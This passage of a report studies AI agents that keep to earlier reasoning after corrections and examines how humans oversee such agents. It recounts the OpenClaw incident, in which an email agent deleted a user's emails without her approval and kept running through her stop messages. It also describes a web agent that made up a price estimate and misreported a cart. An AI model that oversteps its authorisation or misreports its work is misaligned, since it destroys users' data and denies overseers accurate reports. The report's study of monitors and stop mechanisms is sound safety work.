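Wan and colleagues used a similar method, in which a model chose an action with a long history and with a short one, and was then trained to prefer the choice it made with the short history. Combined with periodic clearing of the history, this training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

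### Training a model to use later corrections

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed corrections from users more directly in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They studied two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds details over several messages, as in the snowball problem described earlier. In the other, the user first states the whole problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. For example, the user might say that Jay makes 30 snowballs an hour and later change this to 20.

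#### Measuring inertia

The researchers use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to keep its earlier reasoning after new information arrives. To measure it, they asked GPT-4o to rate how closely the model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous one. The similarity was usually strong, and about as strong in conversations that ended with a wrong answer as in those that ended with a right one. The models therefore kept bad reasoning as readily as good reasoning, which is a problem even though high similarity alone is not a fault.

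GPT-4o also classified the causes of wrong final answers. The researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed about 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to the final turn.

#### Using the single-turn answer as an anchor

The training relies on the model's ability to solve the same problem in a single message. The researchers selected conversations in which the model did worse than when it was given the complete, correct problem. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's final answers.

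Part of the reward is for a correct answer. The other part, the anchor, measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply after seeing the complete problem:

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid \text{complete problem}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $m_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, $m_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probabilities. If a reply's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the anchor reward would be the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. A reply that still used Jay's old rate would usually score low, because that rate does not appear in the complete problem. The total reward gives the anchor much less weight than correctness.

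The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved. "Standard" is the same reinforcement learning method without the anchor.

| Model | Corrections: before | Standard | With anchor | Added details: before | Standard | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
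| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

The anchor clearly helped when users added details. For corrections, standard reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, and the anchor changed the result by no more than 2 points either way. Simpler training methods usually lowered scores after corrections. Teaching the models to imitate correct answers did so in three of the four models, and training them to prefer right answers over wrong ones did so in all four.

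After training with the anchor, the models still built on good earlier answers but followed bad ones less closely. The training used only mathematics, yet scores on coding problems with added details also rose by 4 to 18 points. Training with the anchor alone worked nearly as well in tests, so the method might suit tasks where software can't check the answer.

The method can't teach a model to solve a problem that it fails even with complete information. The corrections in these conversations were always right, so the results don't show whether the training makes a model more likely to accept a false correction.

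### Comparing the remedies

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable. Few studies measured both repetition and success.

| Remedy | What it changes | Study and models | Effect on repetition | Effect on task success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | Deletes the failed attempt | Gumaan: Qwen2.5-0.5B, greedy decoding | Repeated failures rose from 31% to 80% | Fell from 42% to 33% | Loses the error message |
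| Truthful note | Adds the correct value beside the error | Pakhomov and colleagues: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | Not measured | Recovery rose from 51% to 66% | Someone must know the correct value |
| Record edited to look correct | Hides an error that is still in the world | Same study and models | Not measured | Recovery fell from 50% to 44% | Leaves the agent with a false record |
| Periodic clearing | Keeps only the latest turn | Wan and colleagues: two 8B models, GPT-4o-mini | Not measured directly | Average score rose by 6.5 to 14.5 points over full history | Can lose early information |
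| Guided summaries | Replace the history and point out gaps | JafariRaviz and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | Not measured | Rose on all three tasks, at most from 0.33 to 0.62 | Need designing for each task |
| Parallel runs | Divide the budget among fresh attempts | Same study: several models, including GPT-5 | Not measured | GPT-5 ranged from a large gain to a slight loss | Need a way to choose the best result |
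| Faulty-turn repair | Checks or removes one interpretation | Morosini and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B in the guessing games | Not measured | 8.1 further exchanges, compared with 41.8 after a restart | Needs a list of possible goals |
| Adaptive temperature | Makes output more random after an alarm | Duan, Shieh and colleagues: Klear-8B-SFT, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Loops fell from 26.7% to 22.9% and from 13.7% to 8.2% | Preserved less well than with summaries in strong models | Needs token probabilities |
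| Training on loops | Changes the weights | Chen, Singh and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | Loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and from 38.5% to 12.9% | Little change for 8B; rose from 37.7% to 44.8% for 32B | Retraining |
| Single-turn anchors | Change the weights | Chen, Zhang and colleagues: four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | Followed bad earlier answers less closely | Rose by 5.5 to 15.3 points after corrections | Retraining on problems the model can already solve |

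## What this means for human oversight

Most of the remedies in the previous section require access to the model or its harness. A person overseeing a running agent often has only a chat box, a view of what the agent has done, and perhaps a stop button. Whether a typed correction prevents any harm depends on the model, the person, and the software between them.

### Four steps

An overseer first has to notice the error. The correction then has to reach the agent before the action it is supposed to prevent. Next, the agent has to change its behaviour as instructed (uptake), and the overseer has to confirm that it did.

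The first three steps determine how many errors a single correction fixes:

$$P(\text{fixed}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{deliver in time}) \times P(\text{uptake})$$

Each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Notice | Deliver in time | Uptake | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Better noticing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
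| Better uptake | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Although each of the three steps works at least half the time, nearly two thirds of the errors remain. The weakest step has the most room for improvement. Even an overseer who noticed every error would fix only 45% of them if uptake stayed at 50%.

Confirming whether a correction worked lets the overseer try again if it failed. Suppose the overseer at the starting point spots 80% of failed corrections and makes a second attempt with the same chance of success. The share of errors fixed then rises from 36% to 52%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that there is still time for a second correction, and that an agent that ignored the first is no more likely than before to ignore the second.

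### Whether people notice

The 0.80 for noticing may also be too high. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, and those in the first two worked at a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

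The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised process most.

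The third study tested a new interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

An incident in February 2026 shows how oversight can fail even when the overseer notices the problem within minutes. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. Summer Yue, who directs research on superintelligence alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026), had connected it to her email.

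In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which removed her instruction from the context. The agent then began deleting emails.

Yue's screenshot shows four messages from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, "killed all the processes on the host".

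It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. In the reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. That figure comes from the agent itself, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

#### Did the stop messages reach the model?

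Yue's orders probably did not reach the agent during the run. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), dated 16 January, is apparently a fork's copy of OpenClaw's documentation. It lists several ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. The default was "collect", which held such messages and gave them to the model together in a new turn. OpenClaw documentation confirms that in this mode ordinary messages wait until the current run has finished. If Yue had kept the default, her orders were waiting in a queue while the agent deleted her emails, but she has not said which setting she used.

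The software also recognised some stop commands without involving the model. Commenters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that a plain "stop" would have worked, but none of Yue's messages was just that word. In a release numbered for the day after her posts, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders would end a run today. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the overlap seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

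OpenClaw later changed its default too, and since version 2026.4.29, released in the spring (OpenClaw, 2026), messages sent during a run have gone into that run. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that the model receives them after its current tool calls finish and before it generates its next output. A message doesn't stop a tool that is already running, so if one command is looping through an entire inbox, the message could arrive too late to prevent the damage.

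#### Why this may not be perseveration

Perseveration requires that the evidence against an action was available to the agent. The agent that kept deleting emails after three orders to stop looked like a severe case from the outside. But by Yue's account, compaction had removed the original instruction, and the later orders were probably still in the queue. If so, the agent was carrying out the only task its context still contained.

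If the orders reached the model, the case would meet the definition, because the model could always have stopped. To tell whether they did, we would need to see the text that the harness sent to the model before each command, but Yue's screenshot shows the chat instead.

The agent's apology isn't good evidence of whether the rule was lost, either. When Yue asked afterwards about the missing approval, the agent replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it, which appears to contradict her explanation that the rule was lost. But her question mentioned the missing approval, so the model could have produced the same reply without having had the rule in its context earlier.

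### Practices for overseers

The first practice is to name the alternative whenever the overseer knows it. Claude Opus 4.6 changed strategy when told which one to use but not when asked to reconsider, and agents in text-based games did much better when the feedback listed the legal moves. The scheduling agent should be told "Use date='2026-09-19'" and not just that the format is wrong. The overseer needs to be confident in the alternative, since an agent that follows good instructions may also follow bad ones.

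An overseer should also use the agent's next action, not its apology, to judge whether a correction worked. Models often apologised for an answer without changing it, or claimed to understand feedback and then failed to use it, much like the children who pointed to the right tray and then used the wrong one.

Checking the scheduling agent's next action means reading the date in its next tool call. If an action was supposed to change something, checking it means looking at what it was supposed to change, as the participant with the pizza order could have done by opening the cart. It also helps to check the next few dates the agent enters, since an old response can return.

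Besides apologizing, OpenClaw wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of this file survive compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. Later runs will therefore have the rule in their context, which addresses the loss Yue described, but the safeguard still depends on the model following the rule.

If the same failure happens twice, changing the context is probably better than sending the same correction a third time. For example, the user can start a new session with the right date format in the opening instructions and without the failed calls. The threshold of two is a rule of thumb that no study has tested. Repeating a call once can be sensible after a temporary error, but further failures in the context may make the agent more likely to keep repeating it. Restarting a short task with the correction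 included takes little extra work. On a longer task, the new session also needs the results the agent has already obtained.

The overseer should then fix the damage the agent has done as well as the agent's record. Killing OpenClaw's processes ended the deletions but didn't restore any emails. Anyone who restores them by hand should tell the agent before it resumes, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when their records no longer matched the state of the software they were using.

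Finally, an overseer needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the model reading a message. Even a message that reaches the model can fail. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, obeyed or ignored an order to stop depending on where the harness put it. Software that recognises a stop phrase avoids that problem, but the user has to know the phrase. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, the phrase must be the whole message, and the list of accepted phrases does not include "stop deleting my emails".

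The FAQ also has a gap. It advises users to ask the agent to kill any background process it has started, which makes stopping the process depend on the model again. Shutting down the host computer's processes, as Yue did, avoids this. Withdrawing the agent's access to the email account would too, and might be possible from a phone. Yue discovered that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone only when she needed to, so it makes sense for overseers to test their chosen method on a harmless task first, using the device they will have with them.

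A permission check can make an emergency stop less necessary. Magentic-UI requires the user's approval before an irreversible action. Compaction can delete an instruction with the same purpose, such as "don't action until I tell you to", but not a check that the software enforces. How well the check protects users depends on how carefully they consider each request. One participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

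### When intervening helps

Overseers also have to decide when to step in. Many monitoring systems estimate how likely the agent is to fail and call for help when the estimate is high. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity. What matters is how much better the outcome would be with the intervention than without it:

$$\tau = Q_{\text{intervene}} - Q_{\text{continue}}$$

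Here each $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome after subtracting costs. If the scheduling agent keeps using the wrong date format, it will probably fail, and a correction would probably let it finish the task. If it has no permission to open the calendar, it will also fail, but correcting the date format won't help. A monitor that estimates only the risk of failure would treat the two cases alike.

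Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by replaying agents to the same point in a task several times, then letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with agents based on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred throughout the range of high scores, so no threshold could separate them.

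Rescaling a confidence score to match real outcomes made it a more accurate estimate of risk, cutting its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the resulting decisions were no better. Rescaling changes the scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so a threshold can only divide them into the same groups as before.

Zhang and colleagues cut the monitor's regret from 0.513 to 0.094 by changing only what it learned to predict, from failure to the value of intervening. Regret is the average gap between the result of the monitor's choice and the best result available.

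They then tested monitors on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when a monitor called for help.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Monitor trained on the results of intervening | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

Quitting can be the best choice because the scoring gave 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, with a charge of 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for each step. If a handover needs 20 more steps and succeeds with probability $s$, it beats quitting only when

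$$2s - 1 - 0.05 - 0.20 > 0$$

which requires a success rate above 62.5%. An overseer who considered a failed attempt harmless would quit much less often.

Under that scoring, the best monitor was only 0.030 better than a policy of quitting every task at the first decision. The benefit was smaller on a set of science tasks and very small on mathematics and question answering, where the intervention was just having the same model check its own answer.

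A handover replaces the agent, so these results don't directly show when a written correction is worthwhile. The closest evidence is a pilot in which Zhang and colleagues prompted the same model to repair its own work from eight points. The model completed the task from at most three of them, and prompting it to repair its work did better than letting it continue at no more than one. Eight cases are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern in earlier sections that advice helps when it supplies something the agent lacks and can use. A high risk of failure doesn't show that such advice exists.

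### What Article 14 requires

Some of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and either the provider or the organisation using the system can put them in place. This summary follows the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the amended text as of 27 July 2026.

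The requirements map fairly well onto the four steps:

| Step | What Article 14 asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can monitor the system, detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | How many errors they should be able to catch |
| Deliver in time | People can intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | How quickly the interruption must take effect |
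| Uptake | People can disregard, override or reverse the system's output | Whether the system must follow a written correction |
| Confirm | People can interpret the output correctly, and the system halts in a safe state | How they should check that a correction worked |

The stop requirement is the most relevant to perseveration. The procedure has to allow the system to come to a halt, so a button that merely adds "please stop" to the context would seem a poor fit. The system must also halt in a "safe state", which takes more than killing the process. If an agent stops after cancelling a meeting but before booking its replacement, the user is left with no meeting.

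These rules do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that tidies a personal inbox would probably not count as high-risk under either annex, so even then Article 14 would probably not require an agent like Yue's to have a stop button.

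### Giving way to wrong corrections

Higher uptake is not always better, because an agent that accepts every correction also accepts the wrong ones.

The scripted challenges by Alnasser and colleagues suggest that models often give way. Models kept their original claim about 65% of the time, with or without an apology, and did not keep it in the other 35%. About 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct. If models gave way on factual questions at the same 35% rate, wrong answers could account for at most 4 of those 35 percentage points, and correct answers for at least 31. The real rate on factual questions may be lower, because the challenges also covered other kinds of claim.

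Agents should treat a user's orders differently from a user's claims. If a user tells an agent to stop, the agent should normally stop even if the user is mistaken about the reason, because a pause usually does little harm and the user is entitled to ask for one. The main exception is when stopping midway would leave things in a worse state than finishing the step. If a user claims that the calendar tool takes dates with the day first, the agent should check the tool's description. Agents should therefore obey close to 100% of stop orders, with software enforcing this, but whether they accept a factual correction should depend on the evidence.

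A test of factual corrections needs to measure two errors, keeping a wrong answer after a right correction and dropping a right answer after a wrong one. Let $u$ be the share of right corrections that the model accepts, $w$ the share of wrong corrections that it accepts, and $r$ the share of corrections that are right. The share it handles properly is

$$S = r\,u + (1-r)(1-w)$$

The table applies this to three invented models.

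| Model | Accepts right corrections | Accepts wrong corrections | Handled properly if 90% are right | Handled properly if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Weighs the evidence | 80% | 10% | 81% | 85% |

When the user is right 90% of the time, the model that always yields scores best, even though it can't tell good corrections from bad ones. The same is true whenever more than about 82% of corrections are right. A developer who tuned an agent on feedback from competent users could easily end up with such a model and see only improving scores. A test should therefore report $u$ and $w$ separately. It should also weight the two errors by the harm they do, since wrongly accepting "delete everything older than February" does far more damage than wrongly keeping a date format.

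The hidden-change tests and most of the correction experiments measure only $u$, because their feedback is always or nearly always right. The scheduling agent could be used to test both right and wrong corrections. In half the runs, it would start with the wrong date format in its context, and the user would tell it to put the year first. In the other half, it would start with the right format, and the user would tell it just as confidently to put the day first. The tool's description would stay in the context throughout, so the agent could always check whether the correction was right. Researchers would score the date in the agent's next call, and could then repeat the wrong correction two or three times to see whether persistence alone changes the result.
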